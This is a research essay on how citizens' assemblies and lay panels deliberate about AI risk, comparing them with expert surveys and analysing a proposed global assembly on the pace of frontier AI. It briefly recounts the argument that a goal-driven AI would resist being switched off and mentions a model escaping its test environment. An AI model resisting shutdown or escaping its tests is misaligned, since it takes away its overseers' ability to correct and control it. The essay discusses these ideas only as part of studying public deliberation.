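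The non-profit Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and drew a balanced group of 40 from those who responded, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also says the assembly had 40 members. But KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the fullest account, reports 29. The voting suggests that KNKX's figure is right for the final weekend. One recommendation failed with 79% of the vote, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40. Eleven people may have dropped out, though none of these accounts mentions it.

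Each recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and 35 passed. Among other things, the members wanted:

- humans to make all final decisions;
- the county to tell residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system;
- staff to disclose when they have used AI to answer an email;
- residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks;
- a human oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

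One member explained that the board would classify each AI system by risk and plan the audits. Others wanted the county to try new uses of AI in pilot projects first, and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026) lists this among the recommendations. The recommendation that narrowly failed was for the county to use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace a whole department.

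Requiring a human to make the final decision is popular. The Swiss members and the participants in the agents poll wanted something similar, though their organisers had asked quite different questions. Disclosure had similar support, with 90% of the Swiss respondents saying that AI systems should always tell people they are talking to a machine. But people can hold both views without having thought about catastrophe. In Snohomish, for example, members imagined a machine misunderstanding someone who had rung the emergency services about a heart attack.

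The county's question also excluded the most sceptical position. One member had come hoping to "basically just stop everything", and later said she understood that this was "completely not an option". She had also learned about uses of AI she approved of, such as translation. It's hard to know how much she had changed her mind and how much she had accepted the terms of the exercise.

Another member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators were dismissive when people raised the environmental damage from data centres. She and a few others wrote their own list of recommendations in their free time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add it to the report as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, defended the approach, saying that the facilitators had to keep to the question the council wanted answered (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their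 county's AI policies*). This was a reasonable way to run the meeting, since a county council has some influence over where companies build data centres and almost none over the development of superintelligence. But it means we can infer very little from the fact that the 35 recommendations don't mention larger dangers.

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury with an even narrower task. Residents of Brussels considered an AI system that would share out electricity during brownouts, when supply falls short of demand.

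### The AI Risk Inquiry

No one in any country seems to have directly asked a panel chosen by sortition about superintelligence, loss of control or a pause in AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues for an assembly on the pace of frontier AI, but this is still only a proposal.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Before and after the talk, people said how large they thought the existential risk from AI was, how confident they were, and how much priority it deserved. But people who go to a book talk at Harvard are not a cross-section of the public, and a single talk leaves little time to hear opposing experts or deliberate.

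The AI Risk Inquiry is the closest thing to a lay panel on the subject. Project Save the World, a campaign group associated with Peace Magazine, held it over five weeks from late October 2025. The group's members could register for a fee, and 15 did. They read articles and watched videos at home, then discussed them online each week. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints an edited transcript of the final session.

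The eight people in the last session included three Russian emigrants, an Indian engineer who had walked across 51 countries to promote peace, a Canadian scholar of violent video games and two Californians who work with wildlife. Peace Magazine describes the group as diverse but says that sortition was regrettably not possible. The members came from several countries, but they had all joined an organisation devoted to global dangers and then paid to study one of them, so their level of concern does not show how concerned the public is.

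#### How the group judged the danger

The moderator, Metta Spencer, began by asking whether AI posed a serious threat to humanity. All eight thought it did or could, for different reasons. Some said it depended on how people designed and used AI, and one urged caution but did not want to "throw out everything".

The members treated probability much as some of NASA's participants had. One said that a risk of even 2% or 5% would be unacceptable. Another objected that nobody could estimate the risk or even define it clearly. Neither tried to weigh the danger against AI's benefits or other uses of money, and Spencer did not ask them to.

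Later she asked about AI agents making irreversible decisions against human interests. She explained at some length the argument behind this fear, which is that a machine with any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. She said she was not arguing for this view, but that several famous researchers accepted its logic. The transcript has no comparable explanation of why other researchers reject it. One member called AI agency perhaps the most important issue of all and wanted rules to restrict it. Another wanted people to be able to update or "kill" an AI system in an emergency.

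Members disagreed more about who should control AI. Some wanted companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Others feared that this would help people misuse the models, for instance to manipulate dangerous viruses. The group never settled this, and Project Save the World sets out both positions in its final recommendations.

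#### Whether to pause

Spencer left a pause in AI development off her list of questions. When she raised it, she did not introduce it neutrally: she said that many of its supporters had given up hope of stopping development.

Three of the eight leaned towards a pause. The scholar of video games thought the group's other recommendations could not work without one. One of the Russians said a pause might be necessary but doubted that everyone would observe it. The Indian engineer thought a pause was possible if countries worked together, and was more worried about controlling America than China.

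Two members thought a pause would fail. A former energy executive expected "bad guys" to carry on in secret, and preferred to make research transparent so that others could supervise it. An Australian scientist did not believe that Chinese companies would stop. He suggested monitoring AI training from space, since satellites can detect the heat from large data centres. This would partly address his earlier objection that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and would also make a pause easier to enforce.

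A committee then drafted the recommendations, which the group adopted by consensus. The group agreed that a pause would be ideal until developers can build AI that reliably puts human wellbeing first, but called it "unrealistic" because people already use AI in so many important projects. It asked instead for AI that defers to human preferences and avoids irreversible actions, for international "red lines" with monitoring and penalties, and for a global citizens' assembly on AI, with members chosen by lottery. Spencer had suggested the assembly herself, while admitting that a moderator should not, and the members who responded liked the idea.

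The members' reasons against a pause were about whether it could work, and no member argued that the danger was too small to justify one. The British participants similarly wanted global agreement before anyone used solar geoengineering, but thought such agreement almost impossible. A yes-or-no vote on a pause would have hidden these reasons, because someone who thinks a pause is unnecessary and someone who thinks it is desperately needed but hopeless could both have voted no.

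## The proposal for a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Several members of the AI Risk Inquiry doubted that a pause would work because they expected someone to ignore it. In September 2026 Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and its first digital minister, proposed addressing this problem with a global citizens' assembly that would help set the pace of frontier AI. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They think companies and countries keep racing largely because they can't trust each other to stop, and that an assembly could provide some of that trust.

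### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask for an immediate one.

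On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly. He also promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to the company's systems, similar to what an employee has. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

President Trump did not agree. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the five polls Hendrix collected, 55% to 77% of Americans said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Trump has since said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

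### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang describe a race between AI companies inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials' main argument against binding rules for the race between companies is that China will win if the United States slows down.

People often describe this kind of race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The numbers below are invented. The first number in each cell is our payoff and the second is our rival's.

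| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **We race** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If our rival holds back, we get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If our rival races, we get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So both sides race and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if they both held back. Trust doesn't help, because we would race even if we were certain that our rival would hold back.

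Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a much smaller but certain meal. Here the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough for people to make it safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. In the table, only the payoff for racing alone changes, from 5 to 3.

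| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now the best reply to a rival that holds back is to hold back too, so joint restraint is stable once both sides expect it. Racing is also stable, because neither side wants to be the only one holding back. If *p* is the chance that our rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* to us on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

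This is why Landemore and Tang think assurance matters more than coercion in slowing the race. If each side could see that the others were keeping their word, a world authority that forced everyone to slow down would be unnecessary. But assurance becomes harder with more players. Suppose a single defector is enough to make cooperation fail, and each of five rivals is independently 90% likely to hold back. The chance that all five do is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, which is still low enough that racing would be the better choice on these payoffs.

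### Verification and a witness

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could verify whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, since they would see inside its systems. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to rely on their verdict, and a rival government has even less.

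The assembly is meant to be the credible witness, because companies and governments could not easily dismiss it as a competitor's tool if none of them controlled it.

The assembly would depend on the evaluators for information about the race, because lay people can't tell whether a company has started a secret training run. A government that distrusted the evaluators would therefore have the same reason to distrust the assembly. However, the assembly could choose the standards instead of leaving that choice to the companies. Its members could decide which dangers justify a slower pace, question the evaluators and say publicly whether the answers satisfied them. This might make an honest report more believable, but it would do little to reveal whether a report was dishonest.

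Like an assembly, an international inspectorate with American and Chinese staff would be independent of the companies, and its inspectors would understand what they were inspecting. An assembly's main advantage over an inspectorate is legitimacy, because its members could claim to speak for the people who bear the risk. It is much less clear whether that would reassure a suspicious general in Washington or Beijing.

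### Does the stag hunt fit?

The statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt. In both games, each side gains if its rival holds back, so even a company that intended to keep racing would have reason to praise a joint slowdown. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence for the stag hunt because it requires the companies to give something up, but it doesn't commit them to slowing down.

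The answer also depends on how dangerous a government thinks the race is. Suppose that in the first table racing alone has a probability *r* of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The lead is then worth 5(1 − *r*) on average, which is less than 4 if *r* is above 20%. For the same technology, a government that puts the risk at 5% faces a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 40% faces a stag hunt. If governments think the risk is small, assurance could not work until someone persuaded them that it is larger.

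Trump's remark about winning suggests that he values a lead more than joint restraint. The companies may be in a stag hunt while their governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, a slowdown that the companies arranged among themselves would last only as long as the governments tolerated it.

Penalties can make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust isn't enough. If racing alone reduced a country's payoff by more than 1 unit through lost trade or cooperation, the 5 in the first table would drop below 4 and the game would become a stag hunt. In an August 2026 Noema essay about a global constitution for AI, Landemore suggested that countries that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research and preferential deals on chips and computing power. These penalties would hurt most European countries more than the United States,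 whose companies design most of the chips.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum essay from August 2026, divides AI governance into four tasks and assigns only some of them to assemblies. The second column of the table below applies these tasks to the pace of AI.

| Task | Example | Role for an assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values | How much risk is acceptable in return for faster progress? | Yes |
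| Technical diagnosis | Why did a model get out of its test environment? | No |
| Emergency response | Should a company stop a training run tonight? | Only to set limits in advance |
| Later review | Did the company and the officials stay within those limits? | Yes |

Diagnosis needs specialists who can work fast, and the details could be dangerous if misused. An emergency also leaves no time for deliberation, but an assembly can decide beforehand what officials may do and judge afterwards whether they stayed within those limits.

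Landemore and Tang's proposal fits this scheme in part. How fast to develop frontier AI is largely a question of acceptable risk, which suits an assembly well. Acting as a witness is closer to later review, which may come too late. A party tempted to break the agreement needs to know now whether the others are keeping it. If an assembly confirms next year that everyone kept their promises, that may help the next agreement, but it can't hold this one together. The evaluators would have to report continuously, and the assembly would check from time to time that their reports were honest.

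#### Secret and hazardous information

To judge for themselves whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, members would need details that might help someone make one. Companies and governments also have secrets that they won't share with a few hundred members of the public. The assembly could avoid these problems by setting limits in general terms, such as banning companies from releasing a model that gives an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. The evaluators would then tell members only whether a model had exceeded the limit. This protects the information, but members would have to trust the evaluators on the cases that matter most.

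Tang seems to want much more openness than that. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang told a Japanese broadcaster that every check on AI must be "thoroughly open and transparent" (Tang, 2026, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*). The two positions are compatible if evaluators must disclose how they test a model but not everything they find.

Tang also said in this interview that not everything has to slow down. AI tools resemble means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets. Known safe uses such as translation should speed up, using computing power that would otherwise have gone to the least understood systems. This is more attractive to a government than a general slowdown, and people who benefit from AI may find it easier to accept. It also makes an assembly's job harder, because the most capable models are general-purpose. The same model may translate a medical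 leaflet and find a flaw in a bank's software, so members could not simply class it as a bicycle or a rocket.

### Can an assembly keep up?

The citizens' assemblies in the OECD's database took 47 weeks on average, and a global one also has to deal with dozens of languages. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. At that rate, they would improve as much in 47 weeks as they previously did in about 22 months. An assembly that began by learning what current models can do would finish with an out-of-date picture, though its views on acceptable risk might last longer.

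Landemore shares this worry. In the August essay she wrote that an in-person global process would be right if the world had a few years, but that it might not. She proposed three tiers instead:

1. AI chatbots consult huge numbers of their users and produce a draft within months.
2. People deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can confirm, amend or replace the earlier results.

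The global assembly is the last and slowest part of the August plan. The first tier is fast because it would use the companies' own products, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, each of which has around a billion users. This fits poorly with the September proposal, which requires the assembly to be independent of the companies so that it can be a credible witness. Landemore concedes that a text written this way would have limited legitimacy and that AI models tend to narrow the range of the world's moral views. She would have several models argue with each other to create a record of their disagreements, and would like the United Nations to convene the final assembly.

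The human part can be sped up. Tang has described how Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers in 2024 to ask what to do about deepfake advertisements. It then chose 447 people to match the population, and they deliberated at tables of ten, where they had to convince the rest of the table before an idea could go further. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a rival plan for overseeing very advanced AI, relies on parallel juries and on the claim that each panel can reconvene quickly. A panel that already knows the subject should take less time over its second question than its first. But its members gradually stop being ordinary members of the public, and lobbyists learn who they are.

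### Would governments take any notice?

Landemore does not expect the results of her three-tier plan to be legally binding. She compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She admits that many countries that signed it violate it daily. A norm that gains force over decades may well be useful for AI in the long run, but it is not much help against a race that she says might leave too little time for a normal assembly.

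China poses a further difficulty under any format. Organisers could hardly hold a lottery there without the government's permission, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government once they got home. Beijing would have an easy reason to ignore the assembly if it left China out, as would Washington if Chinese officials supervised the selection.

Some scholars think that enthusiasts for assemblies misunderstand how democracy works. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that real democracy is a struggle over power and resources, which we can at most hope to moderate. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related case for studying lasting publics instead of temporary assemblies, and names Landemore as a leading advocate of the assemblies. A global assembly would have no voters, money or army with which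 to punish a government that ignored it, which is a strong objection to relying on an assembly alone. Landemore's best answer is that a public text gives a coalition something concrete to coordinate around, so unions, parties and campaign groups could take up the struggle.

Public opinion may help the proposal's supporters. Most Americans already want AI to slow down, but Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls give only broad indications of what people think of particular proposals. An assembly could turn this general wish into a specific rule, which politicians would find harder to endorse and then ignore.

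### Other plans, and what has begun

The idea of a global assembly on AI is older than the September proposal. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made the case for sortition in AI policy three years earlier. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) argued that a permanent global assembly could counter rivalry between countries. It reported that one was already being set up but would deal first with climate change.

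Connected by Data, which convened the People's Panel on AI in 2023, lists several less centralised designs in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). In one, local partners hold their own dialogues within a common framework and a global report combines the findings. Another uses digital platforms to involve large numbers of people. A third would create an expert body with money to commission deliberation from existing assemblies, for example by asking a standing climate assembly to consider AI's effect on the environment. This last option would save time and recruitment costs, and could be tried without a new global institution. These three designs aren't meant to reassure rival powers, so they don't need the universal trust that Landemore and Tang's witness does.

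The most active effort is the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and sent out recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. The campaign's aims are much broader than the pace of frontier AI, and communities using the toolkit may prefer to discuss schools or data centres.

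National governments could act sooner. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI. Ireland already has a process for this, because it has held such assemblies before and put their recommendations to a referendum. But an Irish assembly could slow down an American or Chinese company only by influencing what Ireland argues for in the European Union and the UN.

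Nobody seems to have funded or commissioned the assembly that Landemore and Tang propose. Companies have paid for large consultations on narrower subjects. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask almost 81,000 Claude users how they use AI and what they hope for from it. This shows that companies can reach people on the necessary scale. But if the same companies paid for an assembly on how fast they may develop frontier AI, it would have the weakness that Landemore and Tang see in the evaluators.

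## How lay panels and experts differ on catastrophic risk

Comparing a lay panel with experts is fair only if both answered the same question. Among the main cases so far, that happened only in Norfolk.

| Case | Question | Was a catastrophic outcome on the agenda? | What the lay panel said about it | Did experts answer the same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hazards, 2012 | How do ten hazards rank? | Partly; the worst case was 2 million deaths | Influenza first; terrorist nuclear bomb fifth, with wide disagreement | No |
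| Norfolk, 2012 | Which responses to climate change are best? | Partly | Aerosol injection fifth of seven | Yes; they put it sixth |
| NASA forum, 2014 | How should NASA find and deflect asteroids? | Yes | Most would use a nuclear blast on a planet-killer 20 years away | No |
| German jury, 2018 | Should anyone use or research two geoengineering methods? | Partly | Aerosols only as a last resort in a "climate emergency" | No |
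| Boston and Phoenix, 2018 | What solar geoengineering research should go ahead? | Partly | Most tables left aerosol injection out of their plans | No |
| New Zealand groups | Should the country have a gene drive for rats? | No; members raised its spread abroad | 3 of 12 groups decisively in favour | No |
| OpenAI survey, 2023 | What would make AI safe for the public? | Yes, in some of the statements | "Advanced AI" sixth of 15 categories | No |
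| People's Panel, 2023 | What should follow from the AI Safety Summit and Fringe? | Yes, through news of the Summit | Wanted more on safety systems for AI as a possible weapon | No |
| US assembly, 2023 | How risky are four uses of AI? | No | Nothing reported | No |
| British dialogue, 2025 | On what conditions should geoengineering research go ahead? | Yes | Research with safeguards; many would keep use as a last resort | No |
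| Swiss assembly, 2025 | What should society and policymakers do about AI? | In the survey beforehand | No specific proposal | No |
| AI Risk Inquiry, 2025 | Does AI threaten humanity, and what should people do? | Yes | All eight in the last session said it did or could | No |
| AI deliberative polls, 2025, and Snohomish, 2026 | How should companies or a county use AI? | No | Nothing reported | No |

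In Norfolk, lay people and experts mostly agreed, but only twelve people on each side scored the options, so this is weak evidence that the two groups usually agree. The evidence that informed citizens care less about catastrophe than experts do is even less direct, because it usually comes from comparing answers to different questions.

Lay and expert views are a little easier to compare on AI. Experts have answered several surveys about its catastrophic risks, and some of the organisers put the same questions to the public, though without a briefing or any discussion.

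### A Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

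The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of catastrophe. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would adopt practical, cost-effective ones. These are the average answers for the five risks that the experts thought most severe:

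| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

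The experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, at about 17% without new safeguards and 9% with them. Without new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If these 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. But nobody asked the experts for this combined figure, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated, which would make it lower.

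These numbers are high partly because the Delphi study defined "catastrophic" broadly. The term included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Many outcomes that met the definition would not kill or gravely harm a large share of any country's people.

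The experts agreed with some of the lay panels about who should act. They assigned most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to AI developers and governments, and much less to users and the public. Similarly, more members of the 2023 US assembly wanted to hold developers and the organisations that use AI accountable than wanted to blame individual users.

### The same questions to experts and the public

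The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public. The public group consists mostly of keen participants in earlier research and is weighted to match the population.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey on how likely AI is to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The table compares the median answers with those from a tournament the institute held in 2022 and a related survey of 912 college graduates.

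| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI harm event by 2050 (asked in 2026) | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 5% | 6% | 1% |

The public's estimates were lower than the experts' on all three questions, but only slightly lower on extinction. Superforecasters were the most worried about the smaller disaster but by far the least worried about extinction. So it makes little sense to rank the three groups by how much they fear AI in general.

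Members of the public were less likely to expect a major AI disaster but more doubtful that AI would help them. In April and May 2026, 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These views fit the lay panels' interest in jobs, privacy and who makes decisions, which are concerns even without a disaster.

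#### How large a catastrophe?

In the 2026 survey, experts also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid.

The Delphi experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is more than 20 times the higher of the two estimates for 2030. Most of that gap probably comes from the different definitions, since 10% of humanity is about 800 times a million people. But the two groups of experts also seem to disagree. The institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of a major AI harm event by 2031, which requires only 50 deaths. The Delphi experts gave nearly as high a chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, although their definition also included harm to rights and democracy.

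*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 survey that is still a common source for what AI researchers think. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Saying that AI researchers think the risk is 5% therefore hides a large disagreement among them.

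### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The public's estimates of extinction risk in the table depend heavily on how the institute asked for them. The college graduates first gave percentages. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to express each risk as "1 in X".

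| Extinction by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People probably hadn't changed their minds about extinction between the two surveys. Someone who thinks it is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage, because smaller percentages are unfamiliar. The same person may write one in several million after seeing lightning in a list of examples. The second survey introduced the new format and the examples together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. The examples may also have biased answers downward, as the percentage format had biased them upward.

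An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be weaker among experts, most of whom had already formed careful views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still be very large. If a change of format cut experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, an estimated 3% chance of extinction from AI would fall to about 1 in 33,000.

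The briefing can therefore influence a lay panel's answer before anyone has made an argument. NASA's participants considered impact probabilities of 10% or more, which most people can picture. A panel on extinction would have to work with much smaller numbers, or with numbers that specialists dispute. An organiser could ask half the members for percentages and half for odds. If the answers differed by a factor of 100 or more, reporting either as the panel's estimate would be unwise.

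### Likely, but not a priority

People can also think a disaster is likely without wanting politicians to concentrate on it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Although 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it as an important issue. About another 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two issues. So about 7% (2 ÷ 27) of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. These figures are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to what voters ranked highest.

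The poll doesn't establish that these voters don't care, although the magazine's title suggests it. They could name only two issues, so someone who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first while also fearing AI. Others may doubt that any politician can do much about it, as members of the AI Risk Inquiry doubted that a pause would work. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. Some respondents may also have said "likely" to express general unease, without having a probability in mind.

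In polling covered by Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, voters ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues, but it had risen in importance more than any other.

The wording of a question about priorities also makes a large difference. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could agree without giving up any other priority. The Swiss respondents could choose at most two of six priorities, and roughly 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. But all six concerned AI, so respondents did not have to weigh this risk against health care or pensions.

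The Delphi experts rated the severity of each risk and also chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of the experts and concentration of power by 23.5%, the two highest shares. Random choices would have given each of the 24 risks 12.5%, so there was no strong consensus. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th for severity but eighth for concern. Lay participants in OpenAI's 2023 survey ranked a statement about understanding AI and not relying on it too much first, so experts and the public are closer on this issue than the severity ratings alone suggest.

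One reason for the difference may be that only experts on a particular risk rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale missed some of what experts cared about. Lay panels have the same difficulty with scales that others design for them.

### What discussion does to opinions

Group discussion may be part of the reason when a lay panel ends up with different views from experts. Critics worry that talking in groups makes people more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 people from Colorado talked in like-minded groups. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three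 issues and conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree with one another more, according to an account of the same experiment in the University of Chicago's research paper series.

Most lay panels mix people with different views and brief them on several sides of an issue, and the results from such panels are less alarming. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, drawn from 21 deliberative polls. It found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become uniform, to polarise or to adopt the opinions of their more advantaged members. It also found faint signs that groups became more alike and more moderate.

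The AI Risk Inquiry was more like the Colorado groups. Its members had all joined an organisation concerned with global dangers, so discussion could have strengthened fears they already shared. No one surveyed them before and after to find out whether it did.

The groups that ranked US hazards in 2012 also moved closer together, perhaps because they had to agree on a joint answer, unlike participants in a deliberative poll.

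#### A comparison with people who did not deliberate

People often change their answers when they take the same survey twice, even if nothing has happened in between. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, accounted for this with control groups from two large online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll was about the metaverse. The 2023 poll, about generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls.

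The researchers wanted to know whether deliberation changed who agreed with whom. Suppose one person supports a proposal more strongly than another. If that is still true afterwards, the pair has kept its order. Kendall's τ, the measure they used, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that kept their order} - \text{pairs that swapped}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The share of pairs that kept their order is (1 + τ)/2, so τ is 1 when no pair swapped and 0 when half of them did. On the typical question in the 2023 poll, τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, which means that about 66% of pairs kept their order among participants and 69% among controls.

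The difference appeared on 41 of 44 questions, but it was small. Most of the changes in answers also occurred among people who had simply answered twice. The standardised effect size was large (Cohen's *d* of −1.83, where 0.8 is conventionally large), but it measures how consistent the difference was across questions, not how far individuals moved.

Disagreement fell on 40 of the 44 questions in 2023. In 2022 it fell on 43 of 71 and rose on the other 28, but it hardly ever rose among the controls. People with extreme views softened them slightly more if they had deliberated. These results do not establish a general rule that deliberation makes people extreme or that it produces consensus. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, about half of which found more polarisation and half less.

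#### Learning, reflecting and giving examples

What people do before a discussion may matter more than the discussion itself. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning without supplying arguments. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

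People who had talked to the chatbot tended to change their opinions while reflecting, while people in the other two conditions changed theirs after the group discussion. The chatbot also raised the quality of the discussions by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video, on a scale that scores people's reasoning and respect for others. Li and colleagues point to older research on citizens' juries, where members' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion. If this holds for catastrophic risk, the choice of speakers and briefing material influences a jury's verdict more than its discussions do.

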